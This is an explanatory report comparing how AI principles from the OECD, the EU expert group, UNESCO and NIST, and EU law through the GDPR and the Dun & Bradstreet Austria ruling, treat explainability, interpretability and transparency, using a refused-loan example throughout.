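# Explainability requirements in AI principles, how they differ from interpretability, and how defence changes them

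## What explainability, transparency and interpretability mean

Explainability is one of the properties that artificial intelligence (AI) systems should have, according to published lists of AI principles such as the OECD's. Roughly, a system is explainable if someone can give the people concerned an understandable account of how it works or why it produced a particular result. The lists usually include transparency as well, and the researchers who build and study the systems often speak of interpretability. In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Broniatowski (2021) traces interest in these properties to the expert systems of the 1980s. He attributes its return to the spread of much more complex software into ordinary life, including credit scores and visa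 applications.

The three words have no settled meanings. Some careful authors use explainability and interpretability in nearly opposite senses, and others treat them as synonyms. This matters outside the research literature mainly because laws and technical standards use the same words, and companies have to work out what they must disclose and to whom.

### What a refused borrower might be asking for

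Suppose a bank's AI system gives a loan applicant a low score, the bank refuses the loan, and the applicant asks the bank to explain. Zhong (2026) opens *GFGE*, a review and framework for explanation methods, with much the same case, and observes that such a person wants to know why they were refused, whether the decision was fair and what would have changed it. Even leaving fairness aside, "explain" could mean four different things.

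The applicant may not know that a machine played a part in the decision. The bank can disclose in one sentence that it used AI, without revealing anything about the system. The other requests depend on this notice, because an applicant who assumes a loan officer read the file will not think to ask about a model.

The applicant may instead want general documentation of the system: what data the developers trained it on, what the bank uses it for, and how often it is wrong. These facts are the same for every applicant. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, distinguishes explanations of how an organisation designed and deployed a system from explanations of the system's outputs. Standard forms for public documentation are still at an early stage. NIST released a first draft of guidance and templates for comment in July 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST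 Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026).

Most refused borrowers probably have a third thing in mind, the reasons for this particular output, such as debts that were too high or a credit history that was too short. Under the US credit rules that Broniatowski quotes, a lender must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal and accurately describe the factors it considered, so even thorough general documentation would not be enough.

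The last possibility is an account of what the model computed from the applicant's figures at each step and what the intermediate results represented. Few borrowers would want this, but the bank's engineers might, and so might an auditor who suspects that the model has inferred applicants' ethnicity from their addresses.

A bank can supply some of these and lack the others. It might give notice, publish good documentation and state a reason for every refusal. Its staff might still be unable to explain how the model turns an input into an output, even though the bank holds the model and can read every number in it.

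### Models, parameters and black boxes

A model, in machine learning, is a mathematical function that turns inputs into an output and contains adjustable numbers, its parameters. Logistic regression is a simple kind, and a realistic one for loans: FICO, the US credit-scoring company, trained its credit models this way and gave interpretability as a motive, as Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reports. With two inputs it looks like this:

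s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Here x₁ might be the applicant's debt ratio and x₂ the number of late payments; b, w₁ and w₂ are the parameters; and p is the estimated probability that the applicant will repay. With invented values of b = 2, w₁ = −3 and w₂ = −0.5, an applicant with a debt ratio of 0.6 and two late payments gets s = 2 − 1.8 − 1 = −0.8, so p is about 0.31. If the bank lends only when p is above 0.5, it refuses the loan, and anyone can see that the debt ratio lowered the score more than the late payments did.

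A training procedure sets those parameter values, rather than a programmer. It uses data on past borrowers whose repayment records the bank already knows, and adjusts the parameters until the model's predictions match those records as closely as it can make them.

A neural network forms weighted sums of its inputs, passes each sum through a simple non-linear function, and feeds the results into another layer that does the same. Deeper layers therefore receive mixtures of mixtures of the original inputs, such as debt ratios and late payments, and nobody decided what each mixture should stand for. A large network has millions or billions of parameters.

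Having all of a model's parameters doesn't always let a person follow how it reaches a prediction. Lipton describes a strict test: a person should be able to take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. The two-input model passes, but a network with a billion parameters fails because a single pass needs about a billion multiplications, which would take more than thirty years at one a second. ISO/IEC (2025), the international standards bodies that work jointly on information technology, state in a note to their technical specification TS 6254 that a structure of millions of parameters is not usually an intelligible way to represent a decision process.

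After thirty years, the person would have reproduced the output but still might not know what any intermediate number meant. Lipton therefore sets a separate requirement that each part of a model have an intuitive explanation. Simple types of model don't automatically meet either requirement. A very long rule list or a very deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network, and even in a linear model, a single weight can mislead a reader who doesn't know what other inputs the model has. In Lipton's example, the weight linking vaccination to the risk of flu may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or weak immunity.

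A "black box" is a model that people cannot see into, and this term, too, has two senses. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses it for a function that is too complicated for any human to comprehend, or for one that is proprietary. ISO/IEC make a similar distinction with separate terms. A "closed box" gives only its outputs to whoever queries it, and an "opaque box" lacks a structure that people can understand. If a bank keeps its two-input regression secret, the model is a closed box even though the bank's own staff understand it perfectly well. Disclosure remedies secrecy but does much less about complexity, so a large neural network is still opaque after its developer publishes every parameter.

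### Who means what

In Broniatowski's report, an explanation describes the mechanism that led to an output, and an interpretation gives the output's meaning for a user with a particular purpose. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation is that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. When a model recommends rejecting a rental applicant, the explanation gives the coefficients of the logistic regression, puts the applicant's values into the equation and finds the result below the threshold. The interpretation is that the applicant looks like a risk because they have no rental history, so they should build one up.

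Broniatowski bases the distinction on experimental psychology. People form a detailed representation of what they are shown and, in parallel, a simple "gist" of what it means, and they prefer to decide on the gist. This is a fair reason to think that engineers and borrowers need different things, but it doesn't establish which of those things should be called an "explanation". The rental case blurs the distinction somewhat, because the same missing history appears on both sides of it. Broniatowski also offers "your application was rejected because you don't have a rental history" as a causal explanation that a human might give.

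The definitions matter because NIST carried them into its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The framework's chapter on trustworthiness, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), uses transparency for "what happened" in a system, explainability for "how" it reached a decision, and interpretability for "why" it did so and what the decision means to the user. The borrower's request for reasons would come mainly under interpretability. NIST is revising the framework, but the changes that the White House asked for in July 2025 concern references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). NIST does not always separate the terms this way. Under its 2021 report on four principles of explainable AI, an explainable system should deliver evidence or reasons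 in a form that individual users understand and that correctly reflects the system's process, so explainability there includes part of what the framework calls interpretability.

Many machine-learning writers define the terms in almost the opposite way. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026), for example, defines interpretability as how well a human can understand a model's internal mechanics, and explainability as the ability to give a reason for a specific output after the fact. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people who work on language software in industry and universities what the words meant. Ten tied explainability to a model's outputs, and ten tied interpretability to its internals. Seven thought the words were interchangeable, so at least two people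 must have given one of these definitions but also treated the words as synonyms. Fifteen interviews cannot establish how common each usage is across the field, but they do show confusion among people with at least two years' experience.

I say "almost" for a reason that the interviews bring out.

For NIST, an explanation describes the mechanism behind a particular output, whereas these interviewees mostly meant an understanding of the model as a whole, regardless of its output. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) comes closer to reversing NIST's terms. It uses "interpretability" for a model's inner workings and "explainability" for relating what one finds there to existing scientific knowledge, which is close to what Broniatowski calls interpretation.

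For Rudin, an interpretable model is one whose designers constrained its form from the start so that it is useful to someone or obeys what experts know of the domain. An explanation, in the common usage that Rudin criticises, is a second model built afterwards to imitate a black box. Anyone who follows Rudin would therefore read "make it explainable" as permission to keep the black box. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) notes that papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about interpretability, and vice versa, which makes the literature hard to follow even for specialists.

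Other writers don't distinguish between explainability and interpretability. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a study of what the field can learn from social science, equates them, and *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain things to people in terms they can understand. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes the difference but uses the terms loosely, which it notes is common practice.

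*Explainability in AI Policies* (Nannini, Balayn and Smith, 2023) found no consensus in the standards world on how to define explainability or interpretability. ISO/IEC TS 6254, published in September 2025, makes explainability the umbrella term and defines it as the property of a system that enables a given human audience to understand the reasons for its behaviour. An explanation is the result of expressing those reasons understandably, and an interpretation is the result of a human understanding them, with or without an explanation. The specification notes that some groups call the whole concept "interpretability".

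Under the ISO/IEC definition, an explanation can give either of two kinds of reason. A rationale identifies causes that affected the decision, while a justification is sufficient to support the decision without any assumption about what affected it. Suppose the bank's model marked the applicant down for their address, though their debts alone would have been enough for a refusal. A statement about the debts would be a justification, and therefore an explanation, even though it leaves out the address. It would not satisfy a rule that requires disclosure of the factors actually considered.

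| Source | Explainability or explanation | Interpretability or interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Broniatowski, followed by NIST | The mechanism behind an output | What the output means to its user |
| Most of the experts whom Dhaini and colleagues interviewed | Why a model gave an output | How the model works inside |
| Rudin | A second model that imitates a black box | A model with a form constrained for people's use |
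| ISO/IEC | Reasons expressed so that people can understand them | A person's understanding of the reasons |
| *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* | The same as interpretability | How far an observer can understand a decision's cause |

Definitions of transparency also differ. Lipton describes it as the opposite of opacity, some sense of understanding the mechanism by which a model works. NIST defines it as the extent to which information about a system is available to the individuals who interact with it. ISO/IEC ask for a little more, because they adapted an older definition by replacing "made available" with "communicated". A bank that describes its scoring system somewhere on its website has made the information available, but arguably hasn't communicated it to an applicant it refused.

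From here on, explainability means the ability to give a particular person an understandable account of how an AI system works or why it gave an output. Interpretability means how well people can understand the computation that turns a model's inputs into outputs. Transparency means making information about a system available to someone, so a bank can be transparent to its regulator while telling its borrowers nothing. A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose inner workings they do not understand, whether or not its owner keeps them secret.

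In the loan case, transparency to the borrower covers notice and documentation, explainability covers the reasons for the refusal, and interpretability covers the computation inside the model. Documentation also counts towards explainability if the borrower can understand it. This usage is closer to machine learning's than to NIST's, so an interpretability requirement in a NIST text is mostly a requirement for what this report calls explainability.

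## What civilian AI principles ask for

A principle set is a published list of values or commitments for AI, usually without legal force. Most include transparency or explainability in some form. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) found transparency in 73 of 84 sets, or 87%, which made it the most common principle. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020) treated transparency and explainability as one theme and found it in 94% of 36 prominent documents. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) found a similar theme in a little over four in five of 200 documents. The three teams chose their documents and defined their categories differently, so the figures don't show a trend.

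In these counts, a vague promise of openness has the same weight as a detailed commitment to give people reasons. Jobin and her co-authors grouped explainability, interpretability and plain disclosure under transparency, and noted that the documents varied a good deal in what they meant by it. In a report to its governing Council, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, 2024), an intergovernmental body with 38 member countries, similarly found that most national AI strategies and ethical frameworks list transparency and explainability, but that putting them into practice is complex.

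To establish what a particular text would do for the refused borrower, it helps to ask who must provide the information, who receives it, what it contains, what triggers the duty to provide it, and which words weaken that duty.

### OECD Principle 1.3

The OECD set out its AI principles in the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which ministers revised in May 2024. The principles are not binding, but the G20 drew its own AI principles from them in 2019, and 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, now endorse them, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*. Principle 1.3 covers transparency and explainability.

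The principle's opening sentence, which governs all four of its clauses, says that "AI actors" should provide meaningful information that is "appropriate to the context" and "consistent with the state of art". An AI actor is anyone who plays an active role in the life of a system, including whoever deploys or operates it. In the loan case, this covers both the bank and the company that built its scoring model. The Recommendation asks each to act according to its role but doesn't divide the work between them, so the bank could refer a borrower to the vendor and the vendor could refer them back. Because the information need only be consistent with the state of the art, an AI actor doesn't have to give an explanation that nobody yet knows how to produce, but the standard rises as methods improve.

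Clause (i) concerns a general understanding of AI systems, including their capabilities and limitations. It doesn't specify who should be informed or under what circumstances. A bank could probably satisfy it with a web page explaining what its scoring system does and how often the scores are wrong, which is documentation in the sense used in the previous section.

Under clause (ii), AI actors should make stakeholders aware of their interactions with AI systems, including at work. Stakeholders are all those involved in or affected by AI systems, directly or indirectly, but the clause covers only their interactions with AI. Someone typing to a chatbot is plainly interacting with AI, but a borrower whose form a clerk runs through a model arguably isn't. The OECD's commentary, *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, takes the wider view that AI actors should disclose the use of AI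 in a prediction, recommendation or decision. It adds that disclosure should be in proportion to the importance of the interaction, and that the spread of AI may make disclosure less feasible or desirable in some cases.

Clause (iii) covers the reasons for an output. Everyone affected, including borrowers the bank approved as well as those it refused, should receive plain information on the sources of the data or input and on the "factors, processes and/or logic" that led to the output, so that they can understand it. The "and/or" allows a bank to list the factors without explaining how the model combined them. More importantly, the clause applies only "where feasible and useful", and the principle doesn't specify who judges feasibility or usefulness. In practice the bank would, at least at first, and its own choices can make an explanation less feasible. For example, replacing a logistic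 regression with a large neural network makes the reasons harder to give, and the bank can then cite that difficulty as grounds for not giving them.

Under clause (iv), AI actors should give people whom a system adversely affects information that enables them to challenge its output. The clause has the narrowest class of recipients and no feasibility exception of its own, but it does not specify what the information must include. A bank might argue that the address of its appeals desk is enough, but a borrower who does not know why the application failed would struggle to appeal effectively.

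### What the 2024 revision changed

The OECD's 2019 wording arranged the last two clauses differently. Clause (iii) referred only to enabling affected people to understand the outcome. The information they would need was described in clause (iv), under which people adversely affected should be able to challenge the outcome based on easily understood information about the factors and logic behind the prediction, recommendation or decision. The principle did not include the condition "where feasible and useful".

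The revision moved the description into clause (iii), added data sources and processes to it, and attached the new condition. It also added the reference to capabilities and limitations in clause (i) and left the clause on notice unchanged.

The change is an improvement for an approved borrower, since the plain-language information is now meant for everyone affected. It is less clearly so for a refused borrower. In 2019 they were to have information on both the factors and the logic to support a challenge, subject only to the general qualifications about context and the state of the art. The text now doesn't specify what information should support a challenge, and the plain-language information, whose content it does specify, has a feasibility exception. One can still read clause (iv) as requiring reasons whenever a challenge would be hopeless without them. That reading fits the clause's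 purpose best, but the wording doesn't compel it. The OECD described the change as clarifying what information AI actors should provide.

It also replaced "outcome" with "output" in both clauses. In the previous section's example, the model's output was a repayment probability of 0.31, and the outcome was a refusal, because the bank lends only above 0.5. An explanation of the outcome would have to include that cut-off, which someone at the bank chose, but an explanation of the output could leave it out. The OECD may not have intended to narrow the principle, since its commentary on it still uses "outcome".

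These changes are best checked by comparing the two texts directly. *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024), a summary published on the day of the revision, reports both of them backwards. It says that the information on factors and logic now relates to challenging outcomes rather than understanding them, and that "outcome" replaced "output". A reader who relied on the summary would conclude that the refused borrower had gained information for challenging the decision, when the revision made that less certain.

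A related clause, on traceability, moved from the principle on robustness, security and safety to the one on accountability. Traceability is the ability to follow an output back to the data, design choices and people behind it. *OECD AI Principles (May 2024 update)* (2024), as held in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, states that AI actors should ensure traceability of datasets, processes and decisions over a system's life, to allow analysis of its outputs and responses to inquiries. The clause does not specify who may inquire. An auditor could use such records to learn which past borrowers the vendor trained the model on and who approved the cut-off, but the records wouldn't necessarily show what the model did with one applicant's figures.

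### The EU expert group, UNESCO and NIST

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in 2019, shortly before the OECD adopted its principles. The group called its version of the requirement "explicability". Under the guidelines, developers and deployers should be open about a system's capabilities and purpose and should make its decisions explainable, "to the extent possible", to those directly and indirectly affected. Where a system significantly affects people's lives, they should be able to demand a timely explanation suited to the expertise of whoever receives it, whether a layperson, a regulator or a researcher. The guidelines are voluntary. In July 2020 the group turned them into a self-assessment checklist for developers and deployers, according to the Commission.

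The group was more open than the OECD about what should happen when nobody can explain an output. It accepted that this sometimes happens with black boxes, and asked in those cases for other measures, such as traceability, auditability and clear communication about what the system can do. The need for these measures rises with the harm a wrong output would cause. They are better than a bare exception for infeasible explanations, because the organisation still has obligations, but for the borrower they are a poor substitute for an explanation. An audit may show that a scoring system is accurate and lawful overall without showing why it scored this applicant at 0.31.

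The borrower would do best under UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The United Nations agency for education, science and culture adopted it in November 2021 for its member states to apply voluntarily. Under the Recommendation, people should be fully informed whenever AI contributes to or makes a decision, even if, like the borrower, they dealt only with a clerk. They should then be able to ask the company or public institution for an explanation. If the decision affects their rights and freedoms, they should also have access to the reasons for it and be able to put their case to a designated staff member who can correct it. It is debatable whether an ordinary loan refusal affects rights and freedoms.

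UNESCO separately calls for a meaningful explanation of every decision, even if nobody requests one, unless the effect on "the end user" carries little risk, for instance because it is temporary or easy to undo. In a bank, the end user of the scoring model could well be the loan officer, although the decision affects the borrower. Nannini and colleagues found the same ambiguity across government policy documents, where "end-users" may mean those who operate the system or those who receive the explanation. The recipients may be developers, assessors or the people the decision is about.

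Under UNESCO's text, the level of transparency and explainability should suit the context and impact, and may have to be limited somewhat to protect privacy, safety or security.

Three of NIST's four principles of explainable AI concern the explanations themselves. The system should give evidence or reasons that users can understand and that correctly reflect its process. The fourth, which the September 2021 NIST report calls "knowledge limits", requires the system to operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident in its output. For instance, a model trained on salaried borrowers should not score a self-employed farmer as if the case were typical.

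NIST's principles place no obligation on any person or organisation. They list the properties a system must have to count as explainable, so a bank that never claims to have an explainable system does not breach them by using an opaque one. The draft that NIST published for comment in August 2020 sounded broader because it called for systems to give evidence or reasons for "all their outputs", as Nextgov's *NIST Releases Core Principles to Judge ‘Explainable AI’* (2020) reported. The abstract of the final report no longer includes the word "all".

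NIST is stricter than the OECD, the EU group or UNESCO in one respect, because it makes the correctness of an explanation a separate condition. In the previous section's example, a model marked an applicant down for their address, although their debts alone would have justified a refusal. A letter that mentioned only the debts would be clear and might be useful to the applicant, but it would fail NIST's test. The other texts imply that explanations should be true, since they refer to the factors or reasons behind a decision, but they include no requirement to check.

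| | OECD Principle 1.3, 2024 wording | EU expert group, 2019 | UNESCO, 2021 | NIST, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the information | AI actors, according to their roles | Developers and deployers | AI actors, including public institutions | Nobody; the principles describe the system |
| Who receives it | Stakeholders in general, people affected, or people adversely affected, depending on the clause | People directly and indirectly affected | People subject to decisions that AI informs; users of AI products | Individual users |
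| What it contains | Capabilities and limitations; notice; data sources, factors, processes and/or logic; whatever enables a challenge | Capabilities, purpose and, where possible, explanations of decisions | Notice; reasons; factors and safeguards; sometimes code or datasets | Evidence or reasons that correctly reflect the system's process |
| What triggers it | An interaction, an effect or an adverse effect; nothing for general information | A significant impact on people's lives, for an explanation on demand | A decision that AI informs; an effect on rights; a lasting or risky effect | An output from an explainable system |
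| What softens it | "Appropriate to the context"; "consistent with the state of art"; "where feasible and useful" for reasons | "To the extent possible"; other measures for black boxes | Context and impact; balance with privacy, safety and security | It covers only systems that are meant to be explainable |
| Which of the four requests it meets | Notice, documentation, reasons | Notice, documentation, reasons | Notice, documentation, reasons and perhaps part of the computation | Reasons, on condition that they match the computation |

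### Whether the requirement is too vague

Suppose two banks refuse the same applicant. The first writes that a debt ratio of 0.6 and two late payments lowered the score, and that the debt ratio counted for more. The second writes that it considered credit history and other financial information. Both have given plain information about factors, so both can claim to follow the OECD's clause (iii), but the applicant can learn what to work on only from the first letter.

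Nannini and colleagues examined this weakness systematically. They gathered policy documents from 2018 onwards from official sources in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom, and sorted them into communications, reports, regulations and standards. They left out passages in which "explanation" meant one person justifying a business decision to another. After identifying common themes, they compared the documents with research on algorithms, on how people use computers, and on ethics, looking for mismatches between policy and research.

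They concluded that policies often rest on coarse notions of explanation. The documents mention explainability as a goal without specifying who needs an explanation, why, or what kind. Most of these documents tend to treat it as a tool for managing risk and overseeing systems while promoting innovation, and do much less to give explanations to the people affected. They also found that good work inside a government did not always reach its main policies. They thought NIST's research reports were thorough, but found only a rough version of the terms in NIST's own risk framework.

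Vague wording lets whoever supplies the explanation decide much of what goes into it. Nannini and colleagues worry that a reluctant company will choose the easiest method that looks compliant, or will describe the most presentable parts of its system and omit what a person could act on. They infer this risk from the wording and from earlier research on how companies treat fairness, and did not measure how often it happens. Their survey also covers only three jurisdictions, includes many drafts, excludes international texts such as UNESCO's, and is now partly out of date. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's AI Act has since come into force and that the US government has revoked its 2023 executive order on AI safety. Still, the close reading above suggests that the criticism fits the OECD's text fairly well, even after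 a revision meant to clarify it.

The people who draft principles reasonably argue that no single kind of explanation would work everywhere. NIST's draft (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) starts from the premise that different users need different types of explanation, and describes five categories. NIST's *Call for Comments on Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* adds that the right type also depends on the application and the task. A radiologist checking a scan needs a different explanation from a borrower contesting a refusal. The OECD accordingly lists several options. An AI actor might give the main factors in a decision, the factors that determined it, the data, logic or algorithm behind it, or the reason a similar-looking case came out differently.

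The OECD also gives reasons for not requiring explanations in every case. To make a system explainable, developers may have to reduce its variables to a number people can follow, which could make it less accurate. Explanations can also expose private information or weaken security, and their cost may fall hardest on small companies. The extent of the accuracy loss is disputed. Rudin argues that for structured data with meaningful features, such as credit records, simple models often do about as well as complicated ones. If she is right, banks should rarely be able to rely on the exception for feasibility.

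Nannini and colleagues accept much of this. They report that research has not settled what makes a good explanation, that existing methods are often unstable or unfaithful to the model, and that a developer cannot simply add explainability to a system. A detailed standard written too early might entrench a bad method. They therefore recommend that policies be flexible enough to adapt as research develops but specific enough to impose real constraints.

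This seems right. Dependence on context is a good reason not to prescribe the form of an explanation, but a weak reason to leave open who must supply it, what entitles a person to receive it, or who decides that it isn't feasible. UNESCO's text has to suit hospitals, courts and banks in nearly every country, yet it specifies a member of staff who can hear a complaint and correct the decision. Without favouring any particular method, the OECD could have added to "where feasible and useful" that an AI actor who relies on the exception should explain why and offer an alternative.

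The OECD also defends flexibility on political grounds. Because its principles are not binding, governments can adapt them to local conditions and implement them at a manageable pace. One result is that national rules vary considerably. Digital Policy Alert's *Operationalising the OECD AI Principle 1.3* compares the rules that implement the principle and finds a mix of watermarks on AI output, compulsory disclosures and rights to request information, with details that differ even between countries that chose the same tool. Some of those rules are binding, and the next section explains how EU and US law turned the principle into a duty. More precise wording alone would not have done this because, as Prabhakar and colleagues point out, voluntary guidance can describe a practice in more detail than a statute and still carry no penalty for ignoring it.

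### The missing account of the computation

A refused borrower might ask for four things. The OECD, the EU group and UNESCO all call for three of them, with varying strength: notice, documentation and reasons. They seldom call for the fourth, an account of what the model computed from the borrower's figures at each step.

The OECD comes close to ruling out a requirement to explain a model's internal computation. It says transparency does not generally extend to disclosing proprietary code or datasets, which may be trade secrets and may be too complex to help anyone understand an outcome. "Logic" in clause (iii) could cover the computation, but the information must be plain and easy to understand, and a complete account of a large network would not be. Governments that follow the principles have interpreted them in the same way. The OECD reviewed their transparency measures and sorted the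 examples into three groups: those that require disclosure that AI is in use, those that provide information on how systems function, and those that give the factors behind decisions so that people can seek redress. Helsinki and Amsterdam, for instance, keep open registers of the algorithms their city governments use.

UNESCO goes furthest on disclosure. Where there is a serious threat to human rights, it says transparency "may also require the sharing of code or datasets". That would give an investigator much more to examine, but code and data don't explain how the system computes its outputs.

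UNESCO's definition of explainability is broader. It includes the understandability of "each algorithmic building block" and of how that block contributes to the outcome. The Recommendation doesn't define "building block". If the term means the separate parts of a lending system, such as an identity check, a credit score and a cut-off, the bank can describe each part and its role without opening up the scoring model. If it means the layers and units inside the model, UNESCO is asking for interpretability, which developers cannot currently fully provide for a large network. The Recommendation then says that outcomes and the steps leading to them "should aim to be" understandable and traceable, which suggests that UNESCO knew it was describing an aspiration.

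The EU group's guidelines are similarly ambiguous. They distinguish technical explainability, which concerns decisions that people can understand and trace, from the human choices around the system, such as why an organisation designed and deployed it as it did. Tracing a decision could mean following the computation or keeping a log of inputs, outputs and model versions. The group accepted traceability as a substitute where a model's output cannot be explained, so it presumably had logs in mind at least some of the time.

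There are sensible reasons for the omission. These texts mainly concern people affected by AI, and a borrower, for example, has little use for a record of the billion multiplications behind a decision. When the OECD and the EU group drafted their principles in 2018 and 2019, requiring developers to explain the inner workings of large neural networks would in effect have banned those networks wherever the rule applied.

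NIST's condition of correctness is harder to satisfy without looking inside the system. Suppose the bank's explanation method attributes the score to the debt ratio. To confirm that this correctly reflects the system's process, someone needs evidence about that process from outside the explanation. Anyone can redo the calculation for a two-input regression, but for a large network the bank's engineers would have to test how the score responds when they change the inputs, or study the computation directly. The borrower wouldn't see this work, but the bank would rely on it to give correct reasons in the refusal letter.

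## How European and US law turn the principle into a duty

When explainability is only a voluntary principle, a borrower who is refused credit depends on the bank's goodwill for an explanation. A law makes a specific party responsible for explaining the decision and gives the borrower somewhere to complain. Three European Union laws now apply to explanations of credit decisions: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the AI Act and the Consumer Credit Directive. In the United States, lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s. The most detailed court ruling on what an explanation must contain comes from an Austrian dispute over a phone contract.

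### CK's phone contract

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, began when a mobile operator refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer known in the court papers as CK. An automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells credit assessments, had found her not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", as Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR requires. The company went to court and argued that a trade secret excused it from telling her anything more.

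The Federal Administrative Court ruled against the company in October 2019. The company had sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The court found that nobody could understand from this how the company had arrived at the score.

The ruling became final, but CK still received nothing. Vienna's city council, which had to enforce it, rejected her application because it thought the company had done enough, although the company had added nothing since the ruling. CK went to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which appointed an expert to help determine what the company had to disclose. The expert's list of minimum disclosures came close to a full account of the computation. It included the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different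 data received the same value. To let CK check this information, the company was also to supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Vienna court wanted a way to check the explanation CK had received because it seemed false as well as lacking in detail. According to the information she was given, her credit standing was very good, yet the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. In February 2022 the court asked the Court of Justice, whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, what the GDPR required. The Court of Justice answered on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22.

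### Whether the GDPR gives a right to an explanation

Legal scholars argued for years over whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

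That list does not include an explanation, which appears only in recital 71, in the regulation's preamble. Recitals help courts interpret EU law but do not themselves create duties. A sceptic could therefore read "meaningful information" in Article 15 as a general description of the system, the same for every customer. In the loan case, the customer would then receive documentation of the system rather than reasons for the decision.

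The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that reading, reasoning that people can't properly contest a decision if they don't understand what led to it. The information due under Article 15 must therefore be good enough for people to exercise their rights under Article 22. Together with recital 71, this gave CK "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. National courts in the EU must now follow this reasoning, while the OECD's clause on challenging outputs leaves it optional.

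The right is secure only where Article 22 applies, so it matters who made the decision. A credit agency can argue that it only calculates scores, and a lender can argue that it only relied on the agency. *OQ v Land Hessen*, a commentary on an earlier case, describes a German agency, SCHUFA, that produced scores but did not grant or refuse credit. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that the score is itself an automated decision if the firm receiving it draws strongly on it. That is why Dun & Bradstreet, rather than the phone operator, had to explain itself to CK. The ruling also makes it much harder for a bank and its vendor to send a borrower back and forth between them.

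The GDPR's right to information about automated decisions doesn't help everyone. If a loan officer genuinely weighs the score against other evidence, the decision may no longer be based "solely" on automated processing, and so may fall outside Article 22. Article 15(1)(h) requires information about the logic "at least" in Article 22 cases, but leaves it unclear whether other cases are covered.

### What the explanation has to contain

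The organisation responsible for the processing must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easily accessible. In the Court's view, neither merely handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor describing every step in detail would be concise and intelligible enough.

Under this part of the judgment, a company can't just give a customer a complex formula, but the customer has no clear right to the formula either. The Court quoted European data protection guidelines under which a controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, does not always have to disclose the full algorithm. Most borrowers would lose little without it, but the formula would have helped CK check what Dun & Bradstreet had told her.

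The Court was firmer about difficulty, holding that the controller has a duty to explain however complex the operations are. A lender with an opaque model therefore can't rely on anything like the OECD's feasibility exception.

The Court also suggested that the Vienna judges could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation.

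In the first section's two-input credit model, the bank refused an applicant with a debt ratio of 0.6 and two late payments. With no late payments, the repayment probability would have been about 0.55, above the 0.5 cut-off for approval. With one, it would have been about 0.43, still too low. With two late payments, the applicant would have needed a debt ratio below one third. A borrower could understand and use these statements, and the bank could find them by rerunning the model with altered figures, without knowing what happens inside it. The next section covers how practitioners search for such statements in larger models and how far the results can satisfy these rules.

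The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be true, so a clear and plausible account of the wrong calculation would fail. Among the principles in the previous section, only NIST's include truth as a separate requirement. If the assessment used for the refusal differed from the favourable one that Dun & Bradstreet had shown CK, the company had to explain the difference.

The judgment and its press release differ slightly on how much detail this involves. The English text of the judgment says at one point that the person must be able to understand which data the company used. The press release, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The press release has no legal force, but its version is probably the better guide, because a list of data alone could hardly describe a procedure or a principle.

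In the loan case, the GDPR would require the lender, as the controller, to give reasons. It also requires notice and a little documentation, since organisations must disclose the existence of such automated decisions, the logic involved and the likely consequences, even to people who haven't asked. A lender could probably comply without understanding the model's computation if it had a reliable way to find out how the person's data affected the result.

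### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet's original defence had some support in Austrian law. The national data protection act generally gave people no right of access to their data if access would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR rules out such a provision. Access rights and trade secrets must be weighed case by case, and a member state can't fix the result in advance. According to the GDPR's preamble, secrecy can limit what a person receives but should not lead to a refusal to provide any information.

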